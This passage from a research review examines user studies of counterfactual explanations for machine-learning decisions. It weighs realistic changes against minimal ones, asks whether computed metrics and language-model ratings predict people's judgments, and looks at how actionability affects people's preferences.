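These gains are all computed, and the experiments didn't test whether people found the new explanations more plausible. The method also changes the model's decisions. Part of the improvement comes from removing small but unrealistic changes that would alter the model's prediction, and the researchers acknowledge that this can make the changes in counterfactuals larger on average. If a bank retrained its model this way, its explanations might be more sensible, but some applicants who could previously have got a loan with a small change would need a larger one.

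## Tests that compare realistic changes with the smallest changes

Making a counterfactual more realistic usually makes the change larger. Designers accept larger changes because they expect a better explanation, but only a few researchers have tested realistic changes against minimal ones with people. In their experiments, people who judged or drew counterfactuals tended to favour realistic ones, whereas people who had to learn from counterfactuals did better with the smallest changes.

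### Whether people notice realism

In 2021 Förster, Hühn and colleagues, in *Capturing Users’ Reality*, tested whether people can tell when a counterfactual fits the data better. They trained a neural network to place German houses in one of eight price bands, and used two programs to explain its predictions. The first looked for the smallest change, much as Wachter and colleagues do, but could also handle features that aren't numbers, such as the type of heating. The second also favoured combinations of features that are common among real houses. For one house in need of renovation, which the network put at €200,000 to €350,000, the second program described a similar house in the €600,000 to €800,000 band that was well kept and had floor heating, seven more square metres and two more parking spaces.

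Across 51 houses, the density-guided program typically changed six features, while the minimal program changed three. In the median case, the estimated data density was about 550 times as high around the density-guided program's house as around the minimal program's.

The researchers then surveyed 46 students about houses near their place of study. Each student rated ten houses from 0 to 3 on how real and how typical they seemed. For comparison, the researchers mixed in real houses from the data and fake houses with each feature drawn independently at random.

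| Houses | Average realism | Average typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Density-guided counterfactuals | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| Smallest-change counterfactuals | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Real houses | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Fake houses | 1.06 | 0.82 |

The students noticed the difference, and both advantages of the density-guided houses were statistically significant. But a 550-fold increase in density raised realism by only 0.28 points. In realism, the smallest-change houses were already more than two-thirds of the way from the fake houses to the real ones, so they had little room to improve.

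These ratings don't show that the realistic houses made better explanations, because the students saw each house on its own. In another part of the survey, they saw an actual house beside an altered one and rated whether the two differed "exactly in the variables that explain the difference in price". The density-guided house got the higher average rating in 63% of comparisons, both on this question and on whether the houses differed in too many variables. Neither result was significant at the 5% level.

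The density-guided program also followed some hand-written rules. It could not, for example, replace central heating with "unknown heating", or turn a house that was ripe for demolition directly into one in mint condition. The researchers describe no such rules for the minimal program, so part of its disadvantage may come from a few absurd changes that simple rules would have prevented.

In related work, the same team had 164 people evaluate contrastive explanations and found that coherence was one of three decisive qualities, along with concreteness and relevance (Förster, Klier and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence*). They call an explanation coherent if it fits what its recipient already believes. They later reported that people perceived explanations from the team's method as more realistic, typical and feasible than those from existing methods (Förster,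 Hühn and colleagues, 2022, *User-centric explainable AI*).

The extra changes may not bother people much. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 participants rated counterfactuals on overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. Ratings of complexity appeared to be independent of satisfaction. The result is correlational, and the explanations differed in many ways, but it doesn't support the idea that people want the simplest change available.

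### Which explanations people choose

*Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations* (Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden, 2022) compared the method of Wachter and colleagues with CARE, which looks for changes that resemble observed cases, keep related features consistent, and respect limits on what may change. The 135 participants read about a model's prediction for a stranger called Charlie. For 69 of them, the prediction was that Charlie would earn no more than $50,000 a year, and for the other 66, it was that Charlie would fail a course.

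Participants rated CARE's suggestions as less surprising, more sensible and more realistic to act on. Of the 135 participants, 113 (84%) said they preferred CARE.

This result supports realism less strongly than it appears to, because the explanations also differed in other ways. CARE gave five suggestions and the baseline gave one. The researchers had set CARE never to change gender or race and never to lower anyone's age. The baseline had no such limits and often changed only age, so some participants were told that Charlie would have passed the course if Charlie had been younger. Everyone also saw CARE first. The researchers chose this order so that nothing would influence the ratings of CARE, but it meant participants always judged the baseline's single suggestion after seeing CARE's five.

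The results for the two predictions suggest that realism was not the main reason for the preference. Having five suggestions to choose from is a likelier reason. Participants who read about the course rated CARE higher on all these questions. Those who read about income rated it reliably higher only for the number and variety of its suggestions, which they found no more sensible than the baseline's and, if anything, slightly less realistic to act on. Yet most of them preferred CARE. It received 113 votes in total and only 66 people read about the course, so at least 47 of the 69 who read about income must have chosen it.

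Spreitzer and colleagues think age explains part of the difference between the predictions. For income, the baseline tended to suggest being older, which happens to everyone without effort. For the course, it suggested being younger. If they are right, preventing the baseline from lowering age might have removed much of its disadvantage without making its suggestions any more typical of the data.

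In their 2025 pilot study, Choudhury and colleagues avoided the difference in number by showing participants two single suggestions for each refused loan. One was closer to the original application, and the other was easier to carry out according to weights the researchers had set themselves. Participants preferred the closer suggestion in about 64% of cases. This doesn't show that they preferred closer suggestions to ones they considered easier, because the weights were the researchers' guesses about difficulty, and many participants disagreed with them in their comments. One would rather have moved from a private-sector job to a government one than asked for a smaller loan.

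The researchers had also removed implausible suggestions, such as a lower income, before anyone saw them. Even so, participants sometimes said they picked one suggestion only because the other required an implausibly large change. People may use realism mainly to rule out suggestions, without strongly preferring the most typical of the rest. That would also fit the results for course predictions, where the baseline suggested something impossible, and for income predictions, where it mostly didn't.

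### What people draw when they correct a classifier

Delaney and colleagues' finding that people go well beyond the smallest change comes mainly from an experiment with 42 computer science students. Each student edited 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified, using a cursor to add or erase pixels. For one image, students were told that the program had labelled a 5 as a 3 and asked to make edits that would help it label the image correctly.

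Four algorithms produced counterfactuals for the same digits: the method of Wachter and colleagues, the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise, REVISE, and CEM-PN, which combines small changes with an autoencoder. All except REVISE changed the images significantly less than people did. REVISE changed them more by one measure of distance and about as much by another.

The difference was easiest to see in a pilot study with five students and 30 doodles. The network had mistaken one drawing of a helicopter for a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while most of the algorithms changed a few pixels almost imperceptibly and one, REVISE, found no counterfactual.

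Delaney and colleagues used several computed scores to check how well the edited images represented their new class. The table gives three of them for the digits, and higher numbers mean a better fit. The first is the network's average confidence in the new label over many runs, each with random parts of the network switched off. The second is based on a simple classifier trained only on the 50 edited images and tested on 10,000 real digits. It gives the classifier's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy when trained on 50 prototypes instead. The third compares how densely other images surround the edited image with how densely they surround its neighbours.

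| Who or what edited the digits | Confidence in the new label | Value as training examples | Fit with neighbouring images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 0.62 | 42.7% | 0.04 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 43.2% | 0.04 |
| Van Looveren and Klaise's method | 0.66 | 49.3% | 0.08 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 45.8% | 0.32 |
| People | 0.94 | 50.1% | 0.06 |

People's edits led by a wide margin only on confidence. They were barely better as training examples than the prototype method's edits, and REVISE had by far the best fit with neighbouring images. On another measure, which compares images using the network's gradients, people's edits were the most similar to prototypes of the new class, for both digits and doodles.

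The researchers calculated these scores from the average of all the participants' edits to each image. An average image can't be further from the original than the individual edits are on average, so the typical student changed the digit at least as much as the results suggest. But averaging can make the edits look more typical than they were, since 42 slightly odd 5s may average out to a fairly typical one. The finding that people make large edits is therefore better supported than the finding that they draw prototypes.

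The students may have made large edits because they didn't know how much change was enough, not because they preferred large changes. An algorithm can read the network's score and stop as soon as the label changes. As far as the described procedure shows, the students couldn't check whether their edits had changed the label, so they had good reason to draw an unmistakable 5. The half who were told to make the smallest possible changes made smaller edits, but these were still much larger than those of the algorithms that minimise change. This shows that people can't or don't edit as such algorithms do, even when they try to change as little as possible.

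The task also made the target unusually clear, because the students knew the correct digit for each image and were restoring what its writer had meant. When a model refuses a loan, it usually hasn't misclassified the applicant, and there may be no obvious "correct" version of her application to aim for.

Nobody judged the finished images or tried to learn from them in Delaney and colleagues' comparison, although they call it a definitive test of whether machine-made explanations are plausible. In a slightly more relevant earlier experiment that they describe, 1,150 people drew everyday objects for a classifier to recognise. When the classifier got a drawing wrong, people reported understanding the classifier better if they saw other drawings of the object they had meant to draw. Seeing examples from other classes, such as pears or potatoes for somebody who had drawn an avocado, didn't improve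 their reported understanding. People therefore seem to value typical examples of the right answer, but the experiment didn't compare these with minimal edits.

### What people learn from

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether people learn how a system works better from realistic counterfactuals than from those that make the smallest changes. They expected realistic ones to help more, because repeated examples from the training data might give people a more accurate picture of the system. Instead, participants learned more from the smallest changes.

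Participants played a game in which they started with a zoo of ten aliens and fed them twelve times. At each feeding, they chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model then multiplied the number of aliens by a growth rate between 0 and 2. The rule for this rate was simple but hard to guess. More leaves of plant 2 made the aliens multiply faster, but only if the diet also included one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 made no difference.

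After every second feeding, players saw their last two choices and, for each, a diet that would have worked better. One group saw the nearest counterfactual, and the other saw one taken from the model's training data. Suppose a player had chosen 2, 5, 1, 0 and 0 leaves of the five plants. The nearest better diet might add a single leaf of plant 4, giving 2, 5, 1, 1 and 0. If that diet wasn't in the training data, the other group might see 3, 5, 0, 1 and 1 instead, which adds the crucial leaf of plant 4 but also makes three changes that don't matter.

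The researchers recruited 100 people online in November 2021 and assigned 50 to each group. They excluded 26 for reasons set in advance, such as rushing or giving the same answer to every question, which left 40 people in the nearest-counterfactual group and 34 in the training-data group. The uneven losses could easily be due to chance, but they make the comparison slightly less reliable.

Players in both groups improved, but the number of aliens grew faster in the group shown nearest counterfactuals. The groups differed clearly only at the end, by about 0.7 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.1 in round 12. Averaged over the whole game, they didn't differ reliably. A late gap would be expected if players need time to work out a good diet. Each round also multiplies the result of the last, so even a small advantage in feeding grows quickly.

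The evidence for a difference in round 11 is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.012 suggests. The paper appears to give the test statistics for rounds 11 and 12 in the wrong order, and the p-value for round 11 matches a calculation that doesn't correct for comparing the groups in all twelve rounds. With that correction, it would be about 0.14, so the difference could well be due to chance. The difference in round 12 remains statistically significant after the correction.

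After the game, players said which plants had mattered and which had not, and rated the feedback.

| Measure | Nearest counterfactuals | Training-data counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about which plants mattered (of 5) | 2.85 | 3.21 |
| Correct answers about which plants didn't (of 5) | 3.13 | 3.18 |
| The feedback helped me (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| I could make use of it (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 3.61 |
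| It would help other people (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.65 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Guessing would give 2.5 correct answers, and the group with training-data counterfactuals scored above that on both questions. The group with nearest counterfactuals did so only when naming the plants that didn't matter. So the players who fed their aliens better were no better at saying which plants mattered. This counts against the natural explanation that small changes reveal which plants are relevant, though the questions may have been too crude to detect that knowledge. Players may instead have copied the suggested diets or adjusted their last choice without forming a rule they could state.

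Kuhl and colleagues suggest that "plausible" meant nothing to their players. Someone who knows nothing about the aliens has no reason to think one diet more likely than another, and can judge a counterfactual only by how similar it is to what they chose. By that standard, the nearest counterfactual is the more plausible one. The researchers add that larger changes are harder to take in, and that a near miss may spur people to try harder. They didn't test any of these explanations.

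Knowing the training data might not have helped the players, because it contained little for them to learn. The researchers began with every possible diet in equal numbers and kept a sample so small that at least two-thirds of the diets were missing. If they drew the sample at random, as seems likely, the missing diets were no more unusual than the included ones. A diet of 2, 5, 1, 1 and 0 leaves would be missing only by chance, whereas the 41-year-old with thirty-five years in one job is missing from a bank's data because people don't start such jobs at six. Requiring the counterfactual to come from the data therefore made the changes larger without making the resulting diets more typical. The experiment gives some evidence that larger changes make learning harder, but much less evidence about whether real regularities, such as the link between a house's size and its number of rooms, could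 compensate.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many respects that their results may not conflict at all.

| Study | What participants knew beforehand | What the counterfactual altered | What counted as realistic | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Förster and colleagues, 2021 | Houses in their area | Features of a house | Common combinations of features | Ratings | Realistic houses seemed somewhat more real |
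| Spreitzer and colleagues, 2022 | Work and school in general | Facts about a stranger | Several goals, plus limits on age, gender and race | Ratings and a choice | Most chose the method with several goals |
| Delaney and colleagues, 2022 | Digits and everyday objects | Pixels | Resemblance to the new class | Edits people made | Large edits towards the new class |
| Kuhl and colleagues, 2022 | Nothing | Numbers of leaves | Presence in the training data | Success in the game, knowledge and ratings | Smallest changes led to more success, with no other difference |
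| Choudhury and colleagues, 2025 | Loans in general | A loan application | Ease, as the researchers judged it | A choice | Smallest changes won about 64% of the time |

Knowledge of the domain is the most obvious possible explanation. The students who rated houses had some idea of what homes near their university are like, and everyone knows what a 5 looks like, but the zookeepers had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat. This fits the evidence that people judge an alternative partly by its similarity to events they have heard of. But none of these researchers varied how much participants knew, so the explanation remains untested. Quillien and colleagues used 40 days of records to teach people about the yorgi's appetite. An experimenter could similarly teach half of the zookeepers a normal alien diet before giving them either kind of counterfactual.

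The kind of input matters too. The smallest change to an image may be invisible, and people can't like or learn from a change they can't see. The minimal edits to the digits may therefore have looked nothing like people's own edits because they were imperceptible, rather than because they were unrealistic. In the alien game, by contrast, even a single extra leaf was easy to see. No one has run the same comparison on both images and tables of facts.

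Researchers have tested a few of the other differences within individual studies. Spreitzer and colleagues compared the same two methods on both predictions and found a clear advantage for CARE on one but hardly any on the other, so the decision being explained can change the result. Delaney and colleagues varied the instructions, which changed the size of people's edits but not the overall pattern. Kuhl and colleagues measured success and opinions in the same players and found a difference only in success.

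That last comparison explains much of the apparent conflict. The studies that favoured realism recorded what people thought of counterfactuals or how they drew them, and none tested whether people learned more from realistic ones. A house can look more realistic without helping people predict the model's prices. In a review of the comparisons published by then, Delaney and colleagues wrote that Kuhl and colleagues had found no evidence that people could distinguish the two kinds of counterfactual, and judged that the overall evidence perhaps leaned against minimal changes. Their description of Kuhl and colleagues' study fits the ratings but leaves out the learning curves, which are the strongest evidence for minimal changes.

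The players also used their explanations in an unusual way, to choose their next diet, so a small correction to the previous one was convenient. People judging Charlie's prospects had no further choice to make. A refused applicant is somewhere in between, since she may apply again, but probably much less often than the players, who chose twelve times in a quarter of an hour.

Most of this evidence dates from 2021 and 2022, and no one appears to have independently replicated any of it. Kuhl and colleagues noted that their effect was small and needed confirmation in larger studies. The closest thing to a replication is a later evaluation in which Förster and colleagues tested their own method again. Röber, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, still described experiments comparing subtypes of after-the-fact explanation as "largely nonexistent".

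## Whether computed scores predict people's ratings

The evidence so far suggests that the standard computed scores, such as how few features a counterfactual changes or how close it is to real cases, predict people's ratings poorly. People's own judgments of feasibility seem to predict their satisfaction much better.

### Seven scores and five ratings

Liedeker and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison between computed scores and people's ratings. They used three data sets, MUS, HRT and OBE (apparently for mushrooms, heart disease and obesity), and generated all the counterfactuals with one prototype-guided method. They then selected 85 counterfactuals whose computed scores were distributed roughly as in the full set. Of these, 30 came from MUS, 30 from OBE and 25 from HRT.

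Each of 167 people recruited online rated 12 counterfactuals, four from each data set. They saw the original case in a table beside the altered one, with the changes highlighted. They said whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. The plausibility question was about the explanation, so participants could answer yes because it sounded sensible, without considering whether the altered case could have occurred.

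The five ratings mostly rose and fell together, and a single underlying dimension accounted for 74% of their variation. The researchers therefore also averaged them into a combined quality score.

They compared the ratings with seven computed measures. Two describe the size of the change: the number of features changed and the total distance. Three come closer to measuring realism: the distance to the nearest real cases, the confidence of two separately trained models in the new class, and the "trust score". The trust score, which does not measure people's trust in the explanation, is high when the counterfactual is much closer to real members of its new class than to members of any other class. The last two measure how unrelated the changed features are to one another, and how far the counterfactual changes the features that mattered most to the model.

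Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with combined quality (0.307, p = 0.004), which corresponds to about 9% of the variation in quality. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in size. The trust score's correlation would remain significant after correcting for testing seven measures, but not after correcting for testing all seven against each of the five ratings and the combined score.

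The pooled figures hide larger correlations within the data sets, some of which ran in opposite directions.

| Data set | Measures with notable correlations | Correlation with several of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| MUS | Number of changes, total distance, distance to real cases, unrelatedness of the changed features | −0.38 to −0.64 |
| OBE | Trust score, unrelatedness of the changed features, coverage of important features | 0.37 to 0.52 |
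| HRT | None | Weak and not significant |

The measure of unrelatedness, for example, correlated negatively with ratings in MUS and positively in OBE. A designer who relied on it would improve ratings for one data set and worsen them for the other.

The researchers also tested whether combinations of measures could predict the ratings. They tried all 127 combinations of the seven measures with five kinds of statistical model, and tested each model on counterfactuals it hadn't been trained on. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating, and negative for worse ones. Linear regression averaged −1.25, and even the best kind of model, a random forest, averaged −0.47.

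Random forests did better at predicting satisfaction in HRT, where 95 of the 127 combinations of measures scored above zero. The best combination used three measures and scored 0.33, and adding more measures made the predictions worse. That score is likely to be partly luck, because it is the highest of 127 results.

### Which way the ratings run

The direction of every preference in this study is uncertain because the paper doesn't say whether the researchers reversed the ratings before calculating the correlations. Participants answered on a scale from 1, "definitely yes", to 4, "definitely no", so a lower number means a better rating. The researchers interpret the negative correlations in MUS as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which is right only if they reversed the ratings. If they didn't, people preferred more and larger changes.

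The average ratings in the 2026 paper appear to be unreversed, so lower numbers are better. Understandability has the lowest average, at 1.87. If higher numbers were better, it would be the explanations' worst quality, which is unlikely given an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024) asked 280 people the same five questions about explanations of credit decisions, and most found the explanations understandable. The combined quality score in the 2026 paper is also a plain average of the unreversed ratings, and the researchers say they used it in their later analyses.

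The earlier credit study offers another clue about whether the MUS scores were reversed. In that study, about 35% of participants thought that explanations mentioning one feature had enough detail, compared with 50% for two features and 60% for three. In MUS, the number of changes correlated negatively with ratings of sufficient detail. This would match the credit study if the scores were unreversed, but if they were reversed, it would mean that people found longer explanations less detailed, which would be odd.

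This evidence isn't conclusive, because the credit study included other kinds of explanation and the researchers may have reversed the scores without mentioning it. But if they didn't reverse them, the results on realism also change direction. The pooled result would mean that people gave worse ratings to counterfactuals that clearly belonged to their new class, and the MUS result would mean that people preferred counterfactuals further from real cases.

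Reversing the scale wouldn't change the size of the correlations or the scores' failure to predict ratings. The study is therefore better evidence that the scores are unreliable predictors than that people prefer any particular kind of counterfactual.

### Effects the study could have missed

With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per data set, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a large correlation (0.5) and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. The researchers argue that this is adequate for testing whether a score can replace people's ratings, since the score would need to correlate strongly with them. This is reasonable, but the study could have missed a modest effect of realism.

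The small samples also make it less surprising that adding measures didn't help. For HRT, each model learned from about 20 counterfactuals and predicted the ratings of the other five. A model with seven measures and 20 examples can easily fit chance patterns in those examples, even if all seven measures are relevant.

The counterfactuals may also have been too similar to show whether computed scores predict people's ratings. A prototype-guided method already moves each case towards typical members of the new class, so participants probably saw few very unrealistic alternatives. The average quality of the 85 counterfactuals had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on the four-point scale. If a bank only suggested incomes between £44,000 and £46,000, a study of its explanations would probably find little relationship between the income suggested and how realistic people thought it was, even if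 they would have found £400,000 unrealistic.

Participants also disagreed with one another, and even their average ratings were only modestly reliable, which limits how well any computed score could predict them. If half of the variation in the averages were noise, a score that perfectly captured people's shared opinion would still correlate with the averages at only about 0.71.

### Distance and personal difficulty

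*Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) also found that computed distance predicted people's ratings poorly. The participants were 362 Japanese workers interested in a car loan. They submitted real details about themselves, such as their education, job and working hours, and were refused an imaginary loan. Each then rated five suggested changes, which the researchers had built by comparing the participant with real people from a pool of 4,057. One suggestion changed as few features as possible, another had the smallest total distance, and the other three were random.

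Participants' acceptance of the suggestions did not correlate with distance. They were most willing to act at the smallest distance, and their willingness was constant across larger distances. Every suggestion would have given the participant the profile of somebody in the pool, so even the larger changes did not lead to invented combinations of features. This may have made the larger changes more acceptable than those some algorithms propose.

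Distance may predict people's choices better if it reflects what each person finds difficult. After their pilot study, Choudhury and colleagues tested this with 41 people, using the formula

weighted distance = Σ wᵢ × |change in feature i| / range of feature i

The weight wᵢ is higher for features that a person finds harder to change. Suppose one suggestion raises the nurse's income by 0.1 of the range of incomes, and another cuts her loan by 0.2 of the range of loans. With equal weights, the rise in income has the smaller distance. If she finds her income three times as hard to change as her loan, the weighted distance for income becomes 0.3, and the cut in her loan has the smaller distance.

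The researchers estimated each participant's weights from choices between pairs of suggestions for 25 imaginary refusals. In a second session, participants chose between new pairs in which one suggestion was closer by the ordinary measure and the other was closer by the participant's own weighted measure. On average, they chose the suggestion favored by their own weights 80.2% of the time. General weights based on the pilot study predicted choices much less well. Most participants chose the suggestion that these weights rated as easier only 40% to 60% of the time.

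This is good evidence that a formula can predict choices if it includes information about the person choosing. But the researchers got that information by asking people to make many similar choices, which a bank could not easily do with every applicant. They also proposed a model that first rules out changes beyond a person's limits and then compares the rest by weighted distance. Its reported accuracy of 84% comes from only 32 choices in the study that inspired the model, so it may not hold for new people.

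### Predicting satisfaction from other ratings

Domnich and colleagues instead predicted people's satisfaction with an explanation from their other ratings of it. They describe how they collected the ratings in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* and analyse them in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*.

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios based on the output of counterfactual algorithms, and altered some to make the quality vary more. In one, a person at increased risk of diabetes learns that they would need to lower their glucose from 173 to 130 and raise their insulin from 160 to 181. Other scenarios involved changing something people can't change, such as their age. Participants rated each scenario on satisfaction and seven other qualities. After excluding ten of the 206 participants for careless answers,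 the researchers had 5,880 sets of ratings.

A linear regression estimated how much satisfaction rose with each rating when the other ratings stayed the same. People rated complexity from −2 ("too simple") to 2 ("too complex") and everything else from 1 to 6.

| Rating | What participants judged | Change in satisfaction per point |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Whether the changes would bring about the outcome | +0.36 |
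| Feasibility | Whether the changes were practical and realistic to carry out | +0.36 |
| Completeness | Whether the explanation was sufficient | +0.17 |
| Complexity | Whether it was too simple or too complex | +0.08 |
| Consistency | Whether its parts fitted together | +0.07 |
| Fairness | Whether it avoided bias and sensitive features | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Understandability | Whether the wording was clear | −0.07 |

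If one explanation scores three points higher than another on both feasibility and trust, and the same on everything else, the model predicts satisfaction about 2.2 points higher. Together, the seven ratings explained 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and 72% in scenarios the model hadn't been trained on.

Without feasibility and trust, the other five ratings explained 58%. Feasibility alone therefore adds at most about 18 percentage points to what the other ratings explain. Feasibility could still be important, because people who thought an explanation was infeasible usually gave it low ratings for other qualities too.

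This overlap makes the weights hard to interpret. Participants gave all eight ratings together, in the same order, starting with satisfaction. Someone who disliked an explanation for any reason could have given it low ratings on everything, and some people gave high or low ratings to nearly every scenario. Both patterns would make feasibility look like a better predictor of satisfaction than it is. Testing the model on new scenarios doesn't fix this, because the same people rated those scenarios too.

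The wording adds to the overlap between feasibility and satisfaction. The researchers defined a satisfying explanation as one that "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome". An explanation that suggests an impossible change can hardly do that, so low feasibility almost implies low satisfaction. Someone who mainly wanted to know whether the model discriminated by age might have been satisfied with an infeasible explanation, but this definition gave them little reason to rate it as satisfying.

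A better test would have one group rate feasibility and another rate satisfaction, as Goulding and Friedman did with possibility and familiarity, so that individual rating habits could not explain the connection.

### Why perceived feasibility can matter when computed realism doesn't

The results of Domnich and colleagues are compatible with those of the 2026 study because Domnich's team used people's opinions of an explanation as predictors, while Liedeker and colleagues used formulas. None of the seven formulas measured whether a person could carry out the change, and Liedeker and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the ratings.

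Even a formula designed to capture realism may be only loosely related to what people find realistic. In the survey by Förster and colleagues, houses with a far higher data density seemed only slightly more realistic. Suppose a computed score correlates at 0.3 with perceived feasibility, which correlates at 0.8 with satisfaction. If the score is related to satisfaction only through feasibility, the two will correlate at 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The study by Liedeker and colleagues would probably have missed a correlation of that size within a single data set, even though feasibility strongly affects satisfaction in this example.

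The scenarios also differed. Domnich and colleagues deliberately included very bad explanations, and average satisfaction ranged from 1.4 to 5.2 out of 6. It is much easier to predict that people will dislike advice to become younger than to predict which of two reasonable suggestions they will prefer. The weight on feasibility may therefore mostly reflect people's dislike of impossible changes, which would fit the comments in Choudhury and colleagues' pilot study.

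### Language models as substitutes for raters

Language models might predict people's ratings even if formulas can't, because they are trained on a great deal of text about which changes are hard. Domnich and colleagues tested this on their 30 scenarios. They sorted each scenario's average human rating for each quality into low, medium or high, which gave 240 answers to predict. They tested several models without any example ratings, then trained all except GPT-4 on 80% of the ratings and tested them again.

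Random guessing among the three categories would be right a third of the time. The best accuracy was 63% without training and 85% with it. But the test included scenarios that were also in the training data, with ratings for other qualities. Because people's ratings of different qualities overlap so much, a model trained on a scenario's low trust rating could often infer that its satisfaction rating was low too.

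A stricter test kept six scenarios out of training entirely. The table shows how Llama 3 70B, the best of the trained models, did on both tests.

| Quality | Scenarios partly seen in training | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| All eight qualities | 85% | 81% |
| Satisfaction | 96% | 88% |
| Feasibility | 96% | 67% |
| Trust | 67% | 50% |
| Completeness | 83% | 75% |
| Understandability | 100% | 100% |

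For new scenarios, the model was worst at predicting trust and feasibility, the two ratings with the largest weights in the regression. Its perfect score for understandability was easier to achieve because none of the 30 scenarios had a low average on that rating. The scores for individual ratings are rough, since there were only six new scenarios and each one counts for about 17 percentage points.

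The researchers also trained the model to imitate four individual participants. It predicted about 90% of the ratings correctly for three of them but only 66% for the fourth. A model that imitates the average may therefore predict a particular applicant's views poorly. Newer models may well do better than these 2024 ones, but testing them on six scenarios would be no more informative.

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a whole experiment, a comparison of counterfactual and causal explanations, with seven language models in place of the human participants. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but how closely their answers matched people's depended on the model and on settings such as whether earlier answers were kept in memory. Somebody planning a new experiment would not know in advance which model and settings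 to trust.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) found similar variation among 14 newer models. Each rated how willing an applicant would be to follow 200 plans for reversing a refusal. All 14 gave lower ratings to plans that required larger changes, in line with the study of people that the paper used for comparison. But the rank correlation between the ratings and the size of the change varied from 0.15 to 0.76, so the choice of model would determine whether size seemed to matter hardly at all or a great deal. In the car loan study, Tominaga and colleagues found that people's willingness stayed about the same for all but the smallest changes, so a strong correlation doesn't necessarily make a model more like people.

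Researchers already use language models in this role. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, used them to label which changes take more effort, and found that methods based on pairwise comparisons worked best, but only with these extra labels. *iFlip* (2026) presents a method for editing texts until a classifier changes its prediction, and uses a language model to rate the edited texts for satisfaction, completeness and feasibility. It defines these terms as Domnich and colleagues did, but their participants rated advice to people about things like education and glucose levels. An edited text may not advise anyone to do anything, so a model's accuracy on those scenarios is little evidence that it can judge whether an edit is feasible.

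None of these tests shows whether a language model can predict which of two reasonable explanations a particular person would find more realistic. Domnich and colleagues point out that if a designer uses a model's ratings to select explanations, the explanations may come to fit what the model rates highly instead of what people prefer. The designer could detect this only by collecting new ratings from people.

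## Whether people value changes they can carry out

Ratings of feasibility and satisfaction are correlated, but this doesn't show that feasibility causes satisfaction. Researchers can test this more directly by varying the explanation, for example by comparing advice to borrow less with advice to be older. In such experiments, people usually favour changes they can carry out, though often by a modest margin.

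In *What If (and How ...)?* (2021), Kirfel and Liefgreen used loan decisions to study actionability, and concluded that it shapes how people perceive counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. Tominaga and colleagues object that the explanations in that study didn't use participants' own details, which makes the situation less like a real loan refusal. The word "actionability" also covers several properties that most experiments vary together.

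### What makes a change actionable

Changes differ in whether the feature can change at all, whether a particular person can change it, and how much effort that takes. Nobody can change their birthplace. Many people can raise their income, but a nurse on a fixed pay scale can't. Earning more through extra shifts takes months, while asking for a smaller loan takes a minute.

Software often accounts only for whether a feature can change at all. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) describes a package in which the designer sets each feature's limits once for the whole data set, so income can change either for every applicant or for none.

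Age shows how the properties can come apart. Everyone gets older without any effort, but nobody can choose to be older by next week.

### Easy changes and direct causes

Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2022), in *One counterfactual does not make an explanation*, compared changes that people find easy with changes to the most direct cause. They studied Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how facts influence one another, with probabilities attached. Programs that explain these networks often cite the facts closest to the outcome. In their heartburn network, stomach acid comes directly before heartburn and food comes further back. A person can't directly lower their stomach acid, but they can eat a banana.

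The researchers recruited 54 people online and excluded five for inconsistent answers. The other 49 answered 13 questions about heartburn, a car accident and a loan. Each question offered two counterfactuals, such as "you would not have heartburn if you had less stomach acid" or "if you ate a banana", and participants chose the more useful one. Afterwards, they ranked the facts from easiest to hardest to change and listed any they couldn't change at all. The researchers used each participant's ranking to decide which counterfactual was more actionable for that person.

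| Scenario | Answers | Chose the change they found easier | Chose the change more likely to work, according to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 245 | 67% | 44% |
| Car accident | 196 | 64% | 66% |
| Loan | 196 | 57% | 87% |

(The paper gives 70% for easier changes in the heartburn scenario, but its counts, 165 of 245, come to 67%.)

Participants chose the easier change in 402 of 637 answers, or 63%. About three-quarters of them chose it more often than not, so a few people with strong views can't account for the result. The preference was weakest in the loan scenario, where it could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Even that p-value overstates the evidence, because it matches a test that treats one person's four answers as if they came from four people. In the loan scenario, participants also clearly preferred the more direct cause.

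This preference is surprisingly small, given that the scenarios favoured actionable answers. The character in the loan scenario wants to know what they could change to improve their chances, so a change they can't make is of little use as an answer.

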